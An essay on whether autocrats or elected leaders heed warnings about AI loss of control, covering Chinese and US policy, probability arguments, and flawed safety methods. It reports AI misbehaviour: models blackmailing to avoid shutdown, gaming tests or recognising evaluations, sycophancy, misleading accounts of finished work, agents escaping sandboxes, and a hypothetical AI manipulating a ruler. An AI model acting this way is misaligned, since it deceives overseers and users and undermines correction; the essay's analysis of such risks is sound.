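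Where the press is free, an engineer whose manager ignores her can go to a newspaper. In September 2026 two researchers at the American AI company Anthropic warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction before long, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Companies can also discourage such warnings. Until 2024 OpenAI, another American AI company, pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. But the company dropped the agreements after journalists obtained them.

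### Who could stop an elected leader

An unchecked ruler can override a warning about AI, but so can a president unless somebody can force the president to heed it. Turkey's central bank raised interest rates in 2018 over Erdoğan's objections because it had the legal power to set them. An equivalent agency for AI would need the power to forbid the release of a model that the head of government favoured.

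Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists about nine American agencies and offices that could contribute to the oversight of advanced AI, but none clearly controls the testing of models or decisions about releasing them. A president who dismisses a warning about AI therefore doesn't need to overrule any agency. Congress, the courts and the states can still act against his wishes, but they usually take months or years to do so.

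### Why warnings about AI are easy to override

AI researchers disagree about the danger, so a ruler who wants to go ahead can usually find a respected scientist to support him. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 5 percent, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. Even if experts nearly agreed, he could still find support. If 20 experts assess an unsafe system and each has an independent 10 percent chance of judging it safe, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will.

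A government that heeds a warning about AI and pauses its best projects also gives up economic growth and military strength, and its rivals may carry on. By contrast, Mao gave up little when he called off the sparrow hunt. If two countries each build a system with an independent 10 percent chance of escaping control and harming everyone, the chance that at least one system escapes is 19 percent. A ruler who stops alone lowers it only to 10 percent and gives his rival the lead. If both stop, the risk disappears, but each has to trust the other. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* fear that this distrust could drive humanity "off a cliff".

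The worst outcome can't be tested in advance, either, because a permanent loss of control can't be reversed. Smaller incidents provide some evidence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions two from that summer. Escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion in July, and in August Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. A ruler can treat such incidents as warnings, or conclude that escapes are survivable because people have survived them so far.

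Elected leaders face the same divided experts, costs and rivals. But an unchecked ruler may have caused the experts' disagreement himself, if scientists have learned which answer he prefers.

### A mistake that nobody can reverse

Irreversibility makes a ruler's mistake more harmful, but it doesn't make him more likely to make it. It may even reduce the difference between him and an elected leader, because checks seem to help mostly by ending bad policies sooner, and that works only if there is time to end them.

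Suppose that once warning signs appear, a checked government has a 15 percent chance each month of reversing course, and an unchecked one has a 5 percent chance. If people lose control of AI after one month, the checked government is only 10 percentage points more likely to have acted in time. After twelve months, the checked government has an 86 percent chance of having acted, compared with 46 percent for the unchecked one. After five years, both will almost certainly have acted. On these assumptions, checks matter most if the danger grows over a year or two, for example while people are handing over power stations, weapons and research laboratories to AI systems. They matter much less if a single system escapes overnight.

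### Scientists who build and scientists who warn

Stalin and Mao deferred to scientists who were making something they wanted, produced results they could check, and had a powerful protector. AI developers meet these conditions fairly well. A ruler can try a model himself and compare it with foreign ones, and his ministers gain from its success.

If an unchecked ruler follows the advice of scientists who warn about AI and no disaster happens, he cannot tell whether the warnings were right. Foreign scientists can confirm the warnings, but he may suspect them of trying to hold his country back. Researchers are more likely to be heeded if they offer him a way to keep his own AI systems obedient, which he wants, though he would have trouble telling whether it worked.

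### What a ruler has to lose

Mao stayed in power through the famine, but a ruler who lost control of AI would lose everything, including power. He would therefore have less reason to be careless than a secure ruler whose mistakes hurt only other people. He also has reason to look further ahead than a president who will leave office in a few years, because if he expects to rule for life, the disaster could easily happen while he is still in charge.

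Warnings about AI will deter a ruler only if he believes them, and even then he may go ahead because he fears a rival more. Suppose he thinks that going ahead carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI, while pausing carries a 20 percent chance that a foreign rival gets far enough ahead to overthrow him. Either outcome would destroy him, so he takes the smaller risk and goes ahead. His subjects might consider a foreign victory only one-tenth as bad as losing control of AI. To them, a 20 percent chance of a foreign victory is as bad as a 2 percent chance of losing control, so they would much rather pause. A president who expects to retire peacefully is more likely to agree with them.

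An unchecked ruler can also stop every AI project in his country at once. In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, which wiped out most of an industry worth around $100 billion. An American president who tried to halt all AI development would need legal authority and face lawsuits from some of the world's richest companies.

This advantage is limited. The ruler can't stop foreign projects or recall a model that people have already downloaded. He may also find it harder to slow a campaign than to start one. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes Chinese provinces rushing into AI and duplicating one another's work. The party secretary of Guangxi, which has little AI industry, declared that the region could not be absent. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing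 power and new energy vehicles. The provinces were wasting money, not endangering anyone, but their officials had the same incentive as those of 1958 to show enthusiasm for whatever the leader favoured.

Egorov and Sonin's theory implies that a ruler who feels safe may also appoint more competent advisers. Their warnings would be more accurate, but he could still ignore them.

### A single ruler and an unchallenged one

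"One man decides" can mean that nobody else can launch a dangerous project, which lowers the risk, or that nobody can stop him from launching one, which raises it. Suppose a new AI system is unsafe, and whoever releases it will lose control of it. In one country, a ruler alone decides whether to release it, and he has a 30 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. In another, five companies can each release it without permission, and each has a 10 percent chance of making the same mistake. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore about 41 percent, which is higher than the ruler's 30 percent even though each company is less likely to make the mistake than he is.

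Suppose a single developer is as unreliable as the ruler but needs approval from a regulator, a court and an independent laboratory. Each catches half of the developer's mistakes. The chance that the developer makes a mistake and all three miss it is 30 percent × 0.5³, or about 4 percent.

| | Nobody can stop a release | Three independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker, wrong 30 percent of the time | 30% | 4% |
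| Five decision-makers, each wrong 10 percent of the time | 41% | 6% |

The ruler in this example is dangerous because no one challenges him. But being the only one who can decide makes his country safer than the one with five unregulated companies.

The companies suffer from what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value is the most likely to take it, so the action happens too often even if everyone means well and their judgments are right on average. Bostrom and his colleagues propose that each person give weight to what the others think before acting. If the five companies agreed to release the system only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a wrong release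 would fall from 41 percent to 0.9 percent. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, because the company that most wanted to release the system would be the one outvoted.

These figures assume that the companies make errors independently, which is doubtful. AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and often run similar tests. If all five relied on one test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would be 10 percent instead of 41. Competition could raise the chance. If fear of falling behind doubled each company's chance of error to 20 percent, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 67 percent.

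Shared tests weaken checks. If the regulator, the court and the laboratory all relied on the same evidence, they would miss the same mistakes, and three checks would be no better than one. The risk would be 15 percent instead of 4 percent. A ruler who appoints all three might cause this unintentionally.

The checks also need veto power. Suppose the three bodies can only advise the ruler, and he overrides their objections 80 percent of the time. He then releases the unsafe system about 25 percent of the time, hardly better than the 30 percent expected with no advice. But if each body can veto a release and wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe systems, together they will block 27 percent of them, which gives any government in a hurry a reason to abolish the bodies.

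In practice, no ruler is the only one in the world who can build powerful AI. If two unchecked rulers in rival countries were each independently wrong 30 percent of the time, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one of them released the system. Leaving the decision to a single ruler brings its full benefit only if he governs the whole world or has an agreement with everyone else who can build powerful AI.

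### What Xi Jinping has said about losing control

China is the most important current test of these arguments, but an imperfect one. Xi had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018, and no institution could overrule him on zero-Covid in 2022. But the country has a Politburo, powerful ministries and standing committees of experts, so it isn't a pure case of personalist rule. The leadership also discusses policy in private, so outsiders seldom learn what advisers told it.

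On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke mostly about chips, software, data and talent. He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organization that follows AI safety in China, write that Chinese leaders had never described AI risks as unprecedented before. They add that Xi named no specific technology or concrete danger. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that the official summary does not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

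Xi reportedly spoke about loss of control at another study session, on 30 January 2026, which covered future industries in general. The evidence is thin. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions the remarks in DigiChina's *Forum* on a later speech. The official summary, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated in *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), mentions only the need to "guard against related risks". Such summaries leave out most of what Xi says, so both accounts could be right.

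Xi was more explicit that summer. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" (Trivium China, *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks*, 2026). Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the published text of his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for AI that is "always under human control" and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion on which Xi spoke specifically about loss of control over AI.

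Xi may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean. Chinese officials have long wanted "controllable" AI, and Arcesati points out that this can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Chinese word *anquan* is also ambiguous, since it means both safety and security. But Xi also distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, and Arcesati thinks the first term may mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

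*Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, was much clearer that November. A summary on its website warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI could develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article does not call for slower development. A companion piece on the same website recommends, in a single sentence, both safety limits that nobody may cross and room for industry to experiment.

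In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, while Beijing openly rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and saw the American appeals as an attempt to hold China back. The leadership thus accepts the general warning but refuses to sacrifice speed, as one would expect if the danger fits its existing fears. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Puel (2026) argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the need to preserve party control.

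### Which scientists reach the Chinese leadership

Several scientists with access to China's leaders take the danger seriously. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who runs a large state laboratory, lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, describes a 2021 paper that Gao co-wrote. It concludes that an AI that repeatedly improved itself until it far surpassed people would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures.

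Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is probably the most respected computer scientist in China, and has won the field's highest prize. In October 2023 he and Xue Lan, who chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, joined Western researchers in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. They wanted large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xi has written Yao a letter of high praise, and Xue has lectured at three Politburo study sessions on other subjects. Sheehan thinks senior academics have more influence on AI policy in China than in the United States, where company executives often dominate the debate.

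The lectures are a poor way to bring the leadership unwelcome news. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, party officials choose an expert and work on the text with him. One lecturer said he needed more than three months to prepare, and there can be three dress rehearsals. The newsletter's anonymous contributor believes officials pick people who will deliver exactly what Xi expects. If so, the choice of Gao suggests that concern about AI was acceptable, but the lectures can't show whether anyone has told Xi something he didn't want to hear.

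Zheng Nanning, the lecturer in April 2025, specializes in computer vision. Toner describes him as an old-school researcher from outside the areas of AI that were then advancing fastest. ChinaTalk's contributor emphasizes that Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and had noted that technology had caused disasters before. Xi used the same metaphor in July 2026, but it is too common to show that Zheng influenced him.

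Chinese experts can also disagree in public, at least for now. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao called artificial general intelligence a distant possibility, while Yao wanted an urgent shift towards safety research. Fu quotes many other critics of China's AI policy, most of whom complain about waste, exaggerated claims or lost jobs. In June 2025 Yao spoke of "existential risks" and described a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. These scientists have more freedom than Chinese biologists had in 1958, but none of them has publicly opposed a project that Xi has made his own, which would be a harder test of that freedom.

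### What the Chinese government has done

These statements have led to some rules, most of them general or voluntary. In September 2024 a framework prepared under China's internet regulator included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. An expanded version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. China Daily reports that 17 Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments.

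In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article promises better risk monitoring and safety oversight, along with support for AI research, but it is in a chapter that sets out in general terms what the state will do. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the country's main standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety, and that a state-backed testing institute has extended its tests to dangers from the most advanced models.

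The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are more specific. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users keep the final decision. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow outside safety assessments but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a step Anthropic has suggested. An official said in August that the government was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

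A comparable commitment of money is hard to find, and none of the measures above sets a spending target like the one-third that Yao and Xue had proposed. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes it as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes, but a few months after the launch ChinaTalk's contributor still considered it mostly a place for talking to foreigners. After the Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's forum that China still placed only modest requirements on the most general models. She thinks Beijing worries more about safety now that its models are close to the best in the world, but she leaves open whether this worry is sincere or a bid for international influence.

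### How elected leaders have responded

American scientists and executives were free to warn their government about AI, but President Donald Trump dismissed their warnings. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. That September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

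A year later, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump responded the next day by blaming "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Superville and Tang (2026) in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 22 September he told the UN that he would encourage the technology instead of reining it in, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

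Experts were not united against Trump's decision, but the warning from the heads of competing companies was more credible than most because they had asked for something that would cost them money. Xi has at least acknowledged the danger in his own speeches. Judging only by what the two men have said, Xi has been more receptive, although he faces fewer checks.

Their policies differ less. In June 2026 Trump ordered a process for testing advanced models, mainly for cybersecurity, but companies take part voluntarily. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September the White House announced a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Trump had said 16 days earlier that the dangers wouldn't happen. Public pressure may have contributed to the agreement, since AI was a major issue in that year's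 elections, but many voters were worried about farmland, water and electricity bills.

Other elected officials have gone further than the president. California passed a law in 2025 that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump's order of 29 September aims to bring such state rules under federal oversight, so he may yet weaken them, but he could not prevent California from acting first.

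The European Union has adopted binding rules for the most capable models. Since August 2025, their developers have been legally required to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. European leaders have also given in to economic pressure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying other parts of its AI law by more than a year. Britain's government has repeatedly postponed a bill on advanced AI that it promised in 2024.

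China and the United States are now discussing the dangers of AI with each other. They agreed in September 2026 to set up a formal dialogue on AI, and on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting adds little detail, and neither leader announced that he would slow AI development.

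## Whether a ruler would back an unsound method of AI safety

A ruler who accepts that people could lose control of AI, but doesn't want to slow its development, needs another way to make it safe, and somebody will probably offer him one. If that method resembled Lysenko's promises, it would be quick and cheap, suit what the ruler already wanted, and do well on tests its backers had chosen. It would probably also contain some truth, as vernalization did, and might change how an AI system behaved, at least during the tests.

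Suppose one team tells the ruler that it needs two years, can't promise success and wants him to hold back his best model in the meantime. Another promises a safe model in six weeks and shows him a chart in which dangerous behaviour falls from 22 percent of tests to 1 percent. The chart could be accurate. Researchers at Anthropic obtained almost exactly those results, but they also found out why the drop was less reassuring than it looked.

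### Training on the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this in its own Claude models.

To reduce the misbehaviour, the researchers first generated many similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong, and trained a model on them. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then produced new transcripts in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons for behaving well. Training on those lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and training on roughly three times as much text lowered it to about 1 percent.

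But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits that covered a wider range of situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly in this way and released it. The model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

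Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of dilemmas of every kind, and its developers train it on one kind in ten. The rate falls to 1 percent in those dilemmas, a 95 percent reduction, but only to 18.1 percent across all dilemmas.

This fault differs from the one in Lysenko's farm trials, which had no untreated plots for comparison. Kutasov and colleagues did compare trained models with untrained ones, so they knew that the training had worked on the test. They needed the audits to learn whether it had worked anywhere else. A closer parallel is the replanted fields along Mao's route, which really were full but didn't show what was growing in the next valley. The remedy is similar in both cases. Somebody who doesn't depend on the method's success has to choose where to look, and the promoters mustn't know the choice in advance.

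Unlike a crop, an AI model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalls that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had recognized that they were tests. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, worries that people will also catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

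Methods that need little data or computing time can still be sound. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These conversations contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, but they reduced misbehaviour on the test by about as much and gave better results on the wider audit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

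So a ruler would be wrong to reject a method just because it takes six weeks. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that researchers already know how to measure, which do not include a permanent loss of control.

Experts also disagree about which methods carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early results in which a similar approach, training on documents about aligned AI, made little difference in realistic tests. The models and documents differed, so both results could be right.

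Companies in a race face the same temptation as rulers. Anthropic trained two released models on dilemmas similar to those in a test. It learned of this training's weakness because its researchers ran other tests, and publishing the results did it little harm. If a ruler had praised the six-week method in public, a researcher who ran a separate audit would be in much the same position as a Soviet agronomist who reported that vernalization had failed.

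### Political obedience as proof of safety

Treating an AI's political obedience as proof that it is safe would appeal to an unchecked ruler more than most methods. He can check the model's obedience himself by asking it a few questions. The method also takes little extra work, because his developers have to make the model obey the censors anyway.

People control an AI system only if it follows instructions, including an instruction to shut down. A ruler can therefore reasonably worry that a system that ignores the censorship rules may ignore other rules too. But obeying the censorship rules does not show that a model will obey the others. It may repeat the party's position on every subject and still disable a monitoring program that prevents it from finishing its task.

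China has detailed rules on what AI models may say. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect that November, lists 31 types of risk. At least 90 percent of a sample of a model's output must contain none of them. The model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

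None of the 31 risks is an AI escaping human control. A draft of a companion standard on training data, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts the main risks into four types: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations and violations of other people's rights. The 2025 standard has two more, which concern accuracy and reliability.

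*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, finds that the draft's main purpose was political censorship. Developers had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to refuse more than 95 percent of the ones it was supposed to refuse. Developers could run these tests themselves, though the authorities also run their own before they let a company offer a model to the public. The draft didn't require anyone to try to trick the model into a forbidden answer. It also left out an earlier technical document's instruction to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

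The final standard suggests that developers use their bank of test questions to improve the model and then retest it. This method resembles the first remedy that Kutasov and colleagues tried. It may be good enough for censorship, since officials know which topics they want to suppress and developers can add new ones every month. It would be a poor way to prevent a loss of control, because nobody may have thought to include the dangerous situation in the question bank.

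A misaligned model could also pass the political test almost as easily as a safe one. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is misaligned. After training on political questions, a safe model would pass 99 percent of the time and a misaligned one 97 percent, so a pass would lower the chance of misalignment only to 9.8 percent. If officials instead used an audit that safe models pass 95 percent of the time and misaligned ones 30 percent, a pass would lower it to 3.4 percent.

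Even a relevant test would need to be much stricter. If a model answers 2,000 randomly chosen questions without a single failure, officials can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than 0.15 percent of the time. At that rate, a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day would fail about 15 times a day. That many failures would be a nuisance in a chatbot that gives embarrassing answers but could be a disaster in a system that runs a power grid.

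The Chinese standard was not meant to settle these matters. It applies to services that could influence public opinion, such as chatbots and image generators, although it does require developers to inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. The government has separate frameworks that cover loss of control, so it isn't making this mistake at present. But a company must satisfy the censors before it can offer one of these services to the public, whereas most of its commitments on loss of control are voluntary. If a ruler became impatient, the tests for loss of control would be easier to drop than the censors' requirements.

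### How Elon Musk's views reached Grok

One leader's opinions can affect an AI model even in a private company. Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers people on his social network, X. In May 2025 Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish the instructions and review future changes.

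In June Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was false, blamed the media for the answer and said he was working on the problem. In early July he announced that Grok had improved a great deal. Its published instructions were now not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well supported. On 8 July it praised Hitler in replies to users.

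xAI apologized four days later. It blamed old instructions that had been active for 16 hours, which told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. The company did not connect the episode with Musk's complaints about bias, and the timing alone can't prove a connection.

The next version, Grok 4, is a clearer example. xAI released it on 9 July, and users soon noticed that when asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts first. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that since xAI had made it, it should look up what the company or Musk thought. On this account, nobody at xAI had asked for this. The behaviour was much like that of Prendergast's employee, who works out the boss's view before reporting. xAI then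 instructed Grok to rely on its own analysis instead. That November, Grok's replies to users described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk said that people had manipulated it into absurd praise.

These were failures of accuracy and taste, not of a safety method. xAI also faced outside pressure that a government could limit. Anyone could read Grok's posts, outsiders could test the model and publish what they found, and dissatisfied users could switch to another chatbot. A Turkish court ordered a ban on some of Grok's content. xAI changed Grok's instructions within days each time. A government can ban foreign chatbots, make every ministry use its own chatbot and prosecute people who report that chatbot's failures.

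Law and competition are fairly weak restraints, however. They didn't prevent a series of similar failures in one year, and six days after the posts about Hitler, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. These restraints also work best on errors that anyone can see. If a chatbot leaned slightly towards its owner's opinion on an engineering question, few users would notice.

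### Would AI give a ruler better advice?

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI is more likely to reinforce a ruler's illusions than to correct them, though a ruler whose officials mislead him may hope otherwise. They were writing about machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data and improves through feedback. Governments depend on feedback too. An elected government gets it from voters, newspapers and the opposition, but an autocrat has silenced most of these sources. His AI has to learn from what officials report and what citizens dare to say, and he sets its goals.

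Suppose the police use arrest records to train a program that predicts who will become a dissident. The program will flag people from groups the police already distrust. The police will arrest more people from those groups, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction. In a democracy people can at least protest or sue. Farrell and colleagues also mention Xi's campaign against rural poverty, which he had presented as a triumph of big data and AI. He later acknowledged that some officials had moved villagers into city apartments to improve the statistics.

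Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, concedes that the article offered plausible claims more than proof. He finds better evidence in work by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, who ran 10 million posts from the Chinese network Weibo through a Chinese company's real censorship model. People had censored themselves for so long that their posts were a poor guide to what they might say in a crisis, so training the model on more of them barely helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China didn't censor, improved the model considerably.

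Today's language models learn from text written all over the world, so this problem should affect them less. But China's 2025 standard bars developers from using a source if more than 5 percent of the content they sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that includes political offences. A foreign news site that often criticizes the party could easily fail. Developers may break the rule in secret, as Bit Wise notes. A ruler could also keep an uncensored model for himself, but it would still depend on his officials for this year's harvest figures.

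A ruler might also use AI to identify disloyal officials. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that any such system forces him to choose between missing real threats and punishing innocent people. If 50 of 10,000 officials are disloyal, and the system catches 90 percent of them but wrongly accuses 5 percent of the rest, it will accuse about 540 people, of whom only 45 are disloyal. The remaining officials will become even more careful about what they say, so the ruler will be less well informed.

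The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that a capable AI could take control of a dictatorship by manipulating the dictator. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media. In a country where one person decides everything, it would have to manipulate only that person. Harari thinks this is far more likely than a robot rebellion, and that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

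That trust may be hard to get, since dictators who trust easily don't last long. But the failures that Harari and Farrell's group worry about could happen together. An AI could accurately predict what a ruler likes to hear while having very little information about his villages.

### How a flattering chatbot misleads a rational person

An AI could mislead a ruler without having any plan to do so. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a conversation between a chatbot and a perfectly rational user. She wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

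1. She states an opinion, which she picks at random according to how likely she thinks each side is. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. It tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it accurately. A flattering one gives whichever answer will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent the evidence.
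4. She updates her belief by the laws of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence changes the simulated user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99 percent sure of a falsehood after hearing 12 more pieces for it than against it. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. Users almost never became that sure with an impartial chatbot, but half did when the chatbot flattered them in every round. Flattery in just 10 percent of rounds significantly raised the share who did, and the researchers cite measured flattery rates of 50 to 70 percent for leading chatbots.

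Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two real pieces of evidence supports her 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²). When she states the true one, at least one supports her 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²). A chatbot that always flatters but never lies will therefore strengthen whichever opinion she already holds strongly enough. If she is more than about 71 percent sure of the falsehood, she states it so often that the evidence she hears will, on average, make her surer still. A ruler who has staked a national campaign on a farming method probably starts above that level of confidence.

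Warning users that the chatbot may be a flatterer also helps, because they can learn to discount what it tells them. They notice heavy flattery quickly, but occasional flattery still misleads some of them. A chatbot that selects true facts misleads warned users more often than one that makes facts up, because selection is harder to detect.

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* says that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a single yes-or-no question, and that nobody knows how often real conversations go this way. The user in the model also gets evidence only from the chatbot. A ruler can send his bodyguards to look at a village, as Mao eventually did. But if his ministers all use the same AI to write their reports, he will hear its errors from several people who seem to agree independently. He may also choose a flattering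 chatbot himself. The Decoder mentions a study in *Science* in which users preferred the more flattering chatbots.

### The case for an honest AI adviser

AI advisers could be much better than this. Unlike the officials who exaggerated China's harvests, an AI has no career to protect, and nobody can send it to a labour camp or threaten its family. A rival can't win it over with a post in the next government, so a ruler could have a very able adviser without the risk of betrayal described in Egorov and Sonin's model. In an afternoon, it could compare every county's reported harvest with satellite images and railway records and tell him that the grain didn't exist.

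But training can make an AI flatter people even though it has nothing to fear. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Chandra and colleagues explain that people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. If the ruler's staff did the rating, they would be training the model to agree with the ruler.

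To get honest advice, the developers would have to reward the model for being right. They could, for example, score its harvest forecasts against grain that inspectors later weighed, and hide the ruler's expectations from it during training. They would also have to exempt it from political censorship, because a model barred from criticizing a campaign can't report that the campaign is failing. Independent testers would need to check that the model was honest on questions unlike those in its training and that no rival had tampered with it.

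The evidence on whether developers can do this is mixed. Chen and colleagues reduced deception and flattery, and the improvements carried over to tests not used in training. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AIs doing long tasks sometimes write accounts that persuade reviewers they have accomplished something when they haven't. Occasionally this worked even on a reviewer explicitly told to look for such cheating. Those reviewers could eventually compare the account with the work, but a ruler who asks whether a new AI system is safe to release may have nothing to compare the answer with.

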